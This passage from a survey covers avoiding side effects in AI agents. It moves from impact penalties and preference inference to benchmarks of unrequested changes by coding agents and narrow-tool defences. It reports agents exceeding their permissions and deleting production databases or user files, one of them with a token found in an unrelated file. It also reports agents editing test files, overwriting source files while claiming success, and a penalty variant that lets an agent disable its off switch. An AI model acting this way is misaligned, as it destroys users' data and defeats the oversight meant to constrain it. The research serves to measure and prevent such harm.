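The stepwise baseline also has a fault, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Opening the door therefore brings an unavoidable penalty for the predicted breakage. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. A baseline in which the agent never left home would give it a reason to close the door.

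Flo, summarizing this research for the Alignment Newsletter, described a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding the incentive to undo them. The door and belt examples show why this trade-off is hard to avoid. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's earlier action. People want the agent to do only the first, but a baseline contains no information about what people want.

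Doing nothing may not be harmless either. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues consider a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If that crash is the baseline for measuring side effects, spilling coffee on the seats incurs no penalty.

Designers must also choose whether to penalize only losses of ability or gains as well. When the baseline was a world without the agent, some penalties on losses alone let the agent disable its off switch. Versions that penalized any difference did not, but they make it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

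The 2020 paper proposed rewarding the agent for being able to carry out possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. A future task counts only to the extent that it would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this gives the agent no incentive to interfere with others when every action has a definite result. In such worlds the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, so it may also lead an agent to put the vase back on the belt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concluded that penalties of this kind looked promising for some types of side effects but important challenges remained.

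### Asking which features may change

The agent could also ask the user what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of an environment, called fluents here, into free, locked and unknown. The agent may change free features but not locked ones, and it treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

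Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The robot could also move one of two boxes out of the way and open a door, or take a longer way around the boxes and open the same door. A third box and another closed door are nearby. Asking about everything would annoy the user, so the program first works out which answers could make a difference:

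1. It plans as if every unknown feature were free. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about.
2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The best plan now moves the first box and opens the door, which adds two more features.
3. It continues with other combinations of the features it has found, until no new ones appear.

This leaves four features: the carpet, the door and two boxes. No answer from the user could lead the robot to touch the third box or the other door, so it does not need to ask about them. The four features have 16 combinations, and the program can skip 11 of them because earlier plans cover them.

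If the robot may ask only one question about a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case loss, where the loss is how much better its plan would have been if it had asked a different question. A later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers a robot that has no plan it knows to be safe. This robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

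The parcel robot can calculate the expected benefit of asking a question. If it estimates a one in ten chance that Alice would let it break the vase, asking has a one in ten chance of saving 0.2, or 0.02 on average. That is a fifth of the penalty for one step, so the robot should go around the vase without asking.

Asking works only for features in the robot's model, so the robot that dirtied the rug could not have asked about it. For such cases, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that the user rearrange the room. The robot shows the user some of its planned routes, the user tries a change such as removing the rug, and the robot plans again. They keep the change if it reduces the damage without slowing the robot too much. This method is reasonable for rugs, but it assumes that the side effects are not dangerous, because the user has to recognise them from the robot's plans.

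### Reading preferences from the state of the room

Alice may already have shown what she wants by how she keeps her room. Shah and colleagues start from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been careful to walk around it.

Their method looks for preferences that would make the observed state likely. Let θ stand for how much Alice values each feature, and let s₀ be the state in which the robot finds the room:

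```
P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀
```

The program assumes that Alice usually chose actions that served her preferences. It finds the θ that makes s₀ most probable, taking into account what she was likely to want before s₀ was observed, and adds the inferred preferences to the stated reward.

Suppose someone indifferent to the vase would have a 50% chance of breaking it each day, and someone who cares about it would never break it. If Alice were indifferent, the vase would have a 1/32 chance of being whole after five days. If both attitudes seemed equally likely at first, finding the vase whole makes it about 97% likely that she cares. But if her usual path never goes near the vase, it would be whole either way, so the robot learns nothing.

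Shah and colleagues compared the method with penalties in small grid worlds:

| World | Stated reward only | Distance penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | works | works | works |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | works | works |
| Apples to harvest, no stated reward | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Train needs a battery, which the reward ignores | fails | fails | fails | works |
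| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | works | works | fails |

In the battery world, the robot finds one battery missing and the train still running. It infers that Alice wants the train to run, so it puts in the next battery. The penalties count using up a battery as damage because they do not distinguish side effects that people want from other side effects. In the last world, the inferred preferences fail for the reason just given, although the method saved the vase when the program did not assume it knew where Alice had started.

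The method also depends on assumptions about Alice's past. If the program assumes that she has been acting for 100 time steps and finds only two apples in her basket, it infers that she doesn't care much about apples. Some preferences can't be inferred this way. People want oxygen in the air, but they did not put it there, so the robot would not infer that it should preserve the oxygen. A robot that infers tasks as well as prohibitions may start harvesting apples when Alice has asked for something else.

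The original version requires hand-written features and a complete model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* extends the approach beyond grid worlds by learning the features.

### Side effects of language model agents

Impact penalties have rarely been used directly in agents that work in offices or on the internet. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that existing measures need to observe the state of the environment, which confines them to simple worlds such as grids. SafeLife is a partial exception, because its agent saw only the cells around it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts AUP by replacing the Q-values with any scoring functions the designer chooses. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent is running, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. This addresses the problem that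 the vase survives when λ is fixed at 1 but not when it is fixed at 0.5.

Developers of language models already use something similar to an impact penalty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) says they often keep a model close to its earlier, pretrained version during reinforcement learning. The baseline is the earlier model's behaviour instead of a state of the world. This limits the harm a badly stated reward can do, but it also limits how useful the model can become. The paper suggests learning people's preferences during use as a possible way around this trade-off.

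A language model differs from the robot that knows only a reward for reaching the door, because it has read a great deal about what people want left alone. How well it acts on this is a matter for measurement. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), published in October, tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark lists the changes that the user has authorized. Anything else the agent changes counts as collateral damage, apart from some routine bookkeeping:

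```
collateral damage = changes made − (authorized changes + bookkeeping)
```

The list of authorized changes can be short, like the add and delete lists in STRIPS, because the agent must leave everything else unchanged. For instance, a request to move one meeting in a weekly series does not authorize the agent to cancel the series.

The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 15.2%. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, which have no goal condition, so every run of them counts as reaching the goal. On tasks with a clear request, the figure was 4.1%.

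Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails have that subject. Every model had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of such runs. They also made mistakes about twice as often on items that were part of a series or had related records in other tools as on standalone items.

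A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The benchmark records whether a change was authorized and whether outsiders could see it, but not how much harm it did.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language model agents. The agents could do each other favours that bypassed the intended workflow, and some of these "trap" favours could harm an absent team. Penalizing the harm reduced the share of trap favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents that asked for them fell by the same amount. As with λ in SafeLife, part of the reduction in harm came from the agents doing less.

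In the paper, agents also received automatic reports of the errors their changes had caused elsewhere. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. Unlike the penalty, which is for agents that have no reason to avoid harm, the reports help agents that did not foresee it.

It is hard to train agents to ask about unclear requests. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes agents that were trained on examples of what not to do and then tested on tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of the trained versions learned to ask, so an agent trained this way may still guess between two people called Alex. The paper concludes, as earlier work did, that agents need to see examples of good questions to learn to ask.

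## Unrequested changes by software agents and how to check for them

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Users typically ask it to change one function or one file, but the agent can access thousands of others. In state-tracking benchmarks, a model predicts what an action would change. Researchers can instead let a coding agent act and then compare the files with a copy made beforehand.

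### What coding agents change

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 7,427 tasks from 115 real software projects. In each task, the agent writes the missing body of a function, deletes a file, moves a function to another file, or runs or tests a function. No task requires changes elsewhere, except that moving a function may require updates to the files that use it.

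To check the code, a program parses each file into its imports, variables, classes and functions, and compares each piece with the original. If the agent had to write a function's body, the function's signature (its name and inputs), its docstring (a description inside the function) and the rest of the file should be unchanged. If the agent only had to move the function, the body should be unchanged too. The program also compares the project's files before and after the run to find any that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. It ignores temporary files that the agent removed before finishing.

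Some changes, such as newly installed software, don't show up in the project's files. To check for these, a language model reads the log of the agent's actions and judges whether the agent changed its environment unnecessarily. The same model also judges whether the agent read the right files, wasted computing resources and did what the user asked.

Do and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks with each of ten combinations of agent and model. The table gives the share of runs with each kind of unrequested change:

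| Task and change | OpenHands with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Highest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a function: docstring altered | 59.33% | 2.17% | 59.33% |
| Deleting or moving: function altered | 38% | 30% | 38% |
| Deleting or moving: other files changed | 2% | 8% | 21.5% |
| Deleting or moving: wrong file deleted | 16.5% | 12% | 24% |
| Running or testing: files created | 21% | 79% | 79% |
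| Running or testing: files changed | 13% | 8.5% | 30% |
| Running or testing: environment changed | 16.5% | 28% | 53% |

The two agents differed most on docstrings, which OpenHands with GPT-5 altered about 27 times as often as Claude Code. Rewording a docstring is a mild fault, because it doesn't affect what the function does. Claude Code did much worse on the other tasks than on docstrings. Its 30% for altered functions is an average over four kinds of task, two of which only involve deleting a file, so there is no function to alter. It therefore altered about 60% of the functions it was supposed to move unchanged, compared with 76% for OpenHands with GPT-5. A few of these alterations may have been necessary, for example to stop two files from importing each other.

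Nearly all the wrong deletions came from tasks that asked the agent to delete whatever in a folder relied on missing modules. Do and colleagues had added a file from another project to the folder, where the modules it imports don't exist. GPT-5 deleted at least one file that belonged in the folder in 66% of these tasks when run in OpenHands, and in 92% when run in another agent, smolagents. When the request gave the exact path of the file to delete, neither agent deleted anything else.

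An agent can also do damage while reaching a correct result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, running in smolagents, had to execute one function in a program that summarizes texts. It overwrote one of the project's source files with dummy content, ran the function, deleted the file while cleaning up, and reported success.

The models all date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Do and colleagues also tested Claude Code with only one model, so its low rate on docstrings could come from the model or from the software around it. The software does matter, since Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the environment in 53% of running and testing runs in OpenHands and 11% in smolagents. Do and colleagues trace many of OpenHands's faults to its file tool, which gives the agent permission to write even when it only needs to read.

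The figures for the environment are less certain than the others because they depend on the judge. In a sample of 200 runs, the judge agreed with human annotators about changes to the environment 92.5% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.01. If both figures describe the same 200 runs, the judge and the annotators never flagged the same run, because with 15 disagreements even one shared violation would have made kappa positive. Do and colleagues rightly explain that violations were rare in most tasks, which lowers kappa, but this rarity also leaves little evidence that the judge can recognise a violation.

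### Acting before reading

Moving a function works only if the agent also updates every file that uses it. The user doesn't list those files, just as nobody lists everything that could stop a car from starting, such as a potato in the tailpipe. But unlike the things that could stop a car, the uses of a function are written down in the project, so the agent can find them by reading it.

Agents often start editing before they have read all the relevant files. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to move a function, and five files either defined, used or tested it or would receive it. The agent read two of them and started editing. Do and colleagues report that failing to read the right files was the most common fault in all three groups of tasks, with rates of up to 98.5%. When the task was to write a function that depended on other files in the project, every agent with a published breakdown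 failed to read the right files in at least 65% of runs.

These rates exaggerate the problem, because the judge flags a run if the agent misses one file on a list or reads one file that is not on it. An agent that reads extra files as a precaution therefore fails the same check as a careless one. Claude Code failed it in 73.5% of running and testing tasks, yet carried out 99.5% of the requests. The 98.5% rate comes from Agno, another agent, which failed to do what the user asked in 97.5% of the same tasks, so it hardly acted at all.

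The task with the misplaced file is another reason for doubt. GPT-5 in smolagents failed the reading check in 2% of runs but deleted a wrong file in 92%. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, failed the reading check in every OpenHands run but deleted a wrong file in only 26%. To find out whether a module is missing, an agent has to look for it outside the folder, and the check may count that as reading too much. Do and colleagues also inspected runs by hand and saw agents edit before tracing dependencies, which is better evidence than the percentages.

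### A deleted production database

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version that customers don't use, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It did so with an access token, a kind of digital key, that it had found in an unrelated file.

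The volume held the live database. Deleting it took nine seconds, and some rental firms could no longer find the bookings of customers arriving to collect cars. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours.

When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent said it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would leave everything outside staging unchanged. In the reply that Gizmodo quotes, it added that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model composes an explanation of its behaviour afterwards, so the explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But the loss of the live data shows that the assumption was false.

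Several safeguards also had exceptions that were easy to miss. Railway's website let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API, the interface through which programs send commands, deleted volumes at once. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains that the documented recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the token in this case gave access to the whole account, as Abdelwahab acknowledges on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

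Crane believed that the deletion had also erased the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

The agent had instructions that should have stopped it. By its own account, one of them forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply. A designer who subtracts reward for a broken vase but forgets the electrical socket has the same difficulty.

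More explicit instructions have failed too. In 2025, an agent made by the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent had orders not to proceed without human approval. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. These reports show that an instruction to leave something alone is not a reliable safeguard, though they can't show how often such accidents happen.

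### Stating that nothing else changes

Software engineers had to deal with unstated assumptions about what a program leaves unchanged long before coding agents existed. They often specify a procedure by its preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterward. Suppose a warehouse program's procedure for recording a delivery has the postcondition that the parcel is in the store. A procedure that records the delivery and then erases the customer list satisfies this specification.

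A frame condition rules this out by stating what the procedure must leave unchanged. Written in full, frame conditions are as long as frame axioms, with one equation for every variable the procedure doesn't change. Adding the words "and nothing else changes" is shorter but can be ambiguous, because a postcondition doesn't always determine what has to change. For example, if a procedure must bring a parcel and its label together, it could move either one.

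Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, borrowed explanation closure axioms from research on the situation calculus, with procedures in place of actions and variables in place of fluents. They also proposed an algorithm that generates these axioms from preconditions and postconditions written in a restricted language. Reading the generated axioms can remind the engineer of something the specification left out.

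Many verification tools use a more compact form, the modifies clause, which lists everything a procedure may change. Here is the delivery procedure in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
class Parcel {
  var inStore: bool
  var red: bool
}

method Deliver(p: Parcel)
  modifies p
  ensures p.inStore
{
  p.inStore := true;
}
```

The "ensures" line is the postcondition. The modifies clause lets the method change p but no other existing object. If a programmer adds a line that alters a different parcel, the verifier rejects the method before anyone runs it. A method with no modifies clause may not change any existing object.

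The clause in the example is still too generous, because it covers every part of p. When Dafny verifies a piece of code that calls Deliver, it relies on the specification and ignores the body. It therefore can't prove that a red parcel is still red after delivery, even though the body plainly doesn't touch the colour. Either of these lines fixes this, the first as an extra postcondition and the second as a replacement for the modifies clause:

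```
ensures p.red == old(p.red)
modifies p`inStore
```

A request to a coding agent could include a similar clause. "Complete this function" would allow changes only to the body of that function, which is roughly what SWE-MISBEHAVIOR checks. Dafny proves in advance that every possible run stays within the limit, whereas the benchmark inspects one run after it has finished. Dafny's proof also covers only the program's own memory. If the program calls outside code that deletes files, the proof relies on whatever specification somebody wrote for that code.

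### The frame rule

A modifies clause is useful only to someone who knows which names refer to different things. Deliver(p) leaves parcel q unchanged unless p and q are two names for the same parcel, which programmers call aliasing.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, has a notation that excludes aliasing. The formula x ↦ 1 describes a piece of memory consisting of one cell, at address x, that contains 1. The formula P * R means that the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, with P true of one part and R true of the other. A specification {P} C {Q} means that if P is true at the start, the program C runs without a memory error, and if C finishes, Q is true at the end.

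Suppose the cells at addresses x and y both contain 1, and the command [x] := 5 stores 5 in the cell at x. Does the cell at y still contain 1? Ordinary logic can't settle this, because "the cell at x contains 1 and the cell at y contains 1" is true in both of these cases:

| | x = 100, y = 104 | x = 100, y = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | cell 100 contains 1, cell 104 contains 1 | cell 100 contains 1 |
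| After | cell 100 contains 5, cell 104 contains 1 | cell 100 contains 5 |
| Value at y | still 1 | now 5 |

The formula x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 1 is true only in the first case, since a single cell can't be in both parts of the memory. The frame rule then gives the answer:

```
     {P} C {Q}
-------------------
 {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

If C turns P into Q, it does so next to any separate memory R and leaves R as it was. The only proviso is that C must not assign a new value to a variable that R mentions, because then y, for example, might refer to a different cell afterwards. For the two cells, the proof takes two lines:

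```
{x ↦ 1} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5}                      the command on its own
{x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 1} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 1}      frame rule, R is y ↦ 1
```

The rule is safe because the first line is about a memory that contains only the cell at x. If the program also wrote to the cell at y, it would cause an error in that memory, so nobody could prove the first line. Proving that the program works with one cell therefore also proves that it leaves every other cell unchanged. The proof would have two lines even if R described a million cells. The non-changes follow from what the program needs in order to run, so they don't have to be assumed, as the law of inertia does.

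The rule doesn't help when the parts are not actually separate, and in September 2026 a developer lost more than 48,000 files this way. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that he had asked Claude Code to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave his working files unchanged. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test folder containing 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the working files. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300.

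This user had stated the frame condition, and the agent broke it because "the test folder" and "the working files" were partly two names for the same thing. In the notation of separation logic, the formula

```
test folder * working files
```

was false from the start, so nothing followed about the working files. A cleanup program can guard against this by finding out where each path really leads and refusing to delete anything outside the folder it is allowed to clear. The same check on the volume's identifier might have saved PocketOS's database.

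### Regression tests

Few software projects have specifications that a verifier could check. Most depend on regression tests, which programmers run after a change to confirm that what worked before still works. Unlike a frame condition, which covers every input, each test checks only that one particular call still gives the expected result.

An example from Do and colleagues shows how a change can slip between the tests. A function called fib adds two numbers, cv and lv, and uses 1 and 0 if the caller leaves them out. GPT-5, running in Agno, was supposed to write only the body but also replaced both default values with an empty value. Its version gives these results:

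| Call | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| fib(5, 3) | 8 | 8 |
| fib() | 1 | 1 |
| fib(lv=3) | 4 | 1 |

Tests of the first two calls pass, and only a test that supplies the second number without the first would catch the fault. Suppose an unrequested change affects 1% of a function's inputs and testers choose inputs at random. Twenty tests then have an 18% chance of finding it, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Programmers do better when they choose inputs likely to cause trouble, but they choose them to catch the mistakes they can imagine.

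Regression tests also miss changes that don't affect a tested result, such as a reworded docstring or a stray file. If an agent installs new software, tests can pass on its machine but fail everywhere else. An agent with permission to edit files can also edit the tests. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to complete a single function in OpenHands, and it also installed two packages and modified a test file. It is therefore safer to run the original tests on a clean copy of the project that the agent can't access.

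Comparing files before and after the agent runs catches the docstring, the stray file and the edited test, but it misses indirect effects. If an agent moves a function without updating a file that imports it, that file no longer works even though its text is unchanged. Tests can catch this kind of failure, so a project needs both checks.

Neither check would have protected PocketOS's data. Like a robot's execution monitoring, both find a problem after the action, which is too late if nobody can undo it. The 48-hour delay helps because it gives someone time to notice. Abdelwahab also describes staged changes, a feature of Railway's website that lists every modification for a person to review before any takes effect.

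### Giving agents narrower tools

An impact penalty discourages an agent from making unwanted changes. Another approach is to give the agent tools that can't easily make them. CODE-KIT, a system built by Do and colleagues, takes this approach with five tools. One replaces the body of a named function and preserves its docstring, so an agent that uses it can't rewrite the rest of the file by accident. Another finds every file that refers to a given function. The system also has written rules, such as limiting all changes to what the task requires. For each request, a separate language model selects the few tools and rules that seem relevant.

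They tested the parts separately, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the average rate over all eleven faults that the benchmark measures:

| | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 12.77% | 18.19% |
| Written rules only | 13.02% | 17.04% |
| All five tools | 10.54% | 15.79% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.11% | 12.31% |

CODE-KIT reduced the average by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. Written rules alone made almost no difference, which fits the accidents in which agents ignored their instructions. When the agent had all five tools at once, it sometimes picked the wrong one, so the share of requests it failed to carry out in smolagents rose from 32% to 53%. With CODE-KIT this share fell to 24%, so the agent did not become safer by doing less. With the model Qwen3-Coder, CODE-KIT reduced the average by only 12% in smolagents but still by 32% in OpenHands.

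The average includes the doubtful check on reading files, which accounts for about 43% of the improvement in smolagents. The rates for unrequested changes themselves are more informative:

| Change | smolagents, before and after | OpenHands, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Function or docstring altered | 11.94% → 0.33% | 16.89% → 10.66% |
| Other files changed | 5.33% → 1.67% | 15.22% → 10.11% |
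| Files deleted | 3.33% → 2.50% | 7.00% → 4.39% |
| Environment changed | 6.50% → 7.39% | 26.17% → 16.39% |

The tools almost eliminated altered functions and docstrings in smolagents, as a tool for editing one function should. They did not reduce changes to the environment there, because none of the five tools restricts what the agent does when it runs a program.

The gains were smaller in OpenHands partly because the agent kept its ordinary file editor and command line, which it could use to bypass the new tools. Do and colleagues also compared CODE-KIT with Progent, a system that blocks any action a policy forbids. When the task was to run or test a function, for instance, the policy forbade changing or deleting any file. In OpenHands, Progent reduced changes to the environment further than CODE-KIT did, to 12.22%. But its policies apply to whole files, so an agent that is allowed to edit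 a file can also rewrite its docstrings, just as Dafny's "modifies p" allows a change of colour.

Developers could combine the two methods, using narrow tools for edits inside a file and enforced permissions for everything else. Do and colleagues conclude that the permissions have to cover every tool the agent can use, including the command line. A cloud provider can enforce some of these permissions itself. If the only token on PocketOS's computers had been limited to staging, Railway could have refused to delete a production volume no matter which program sent the command.
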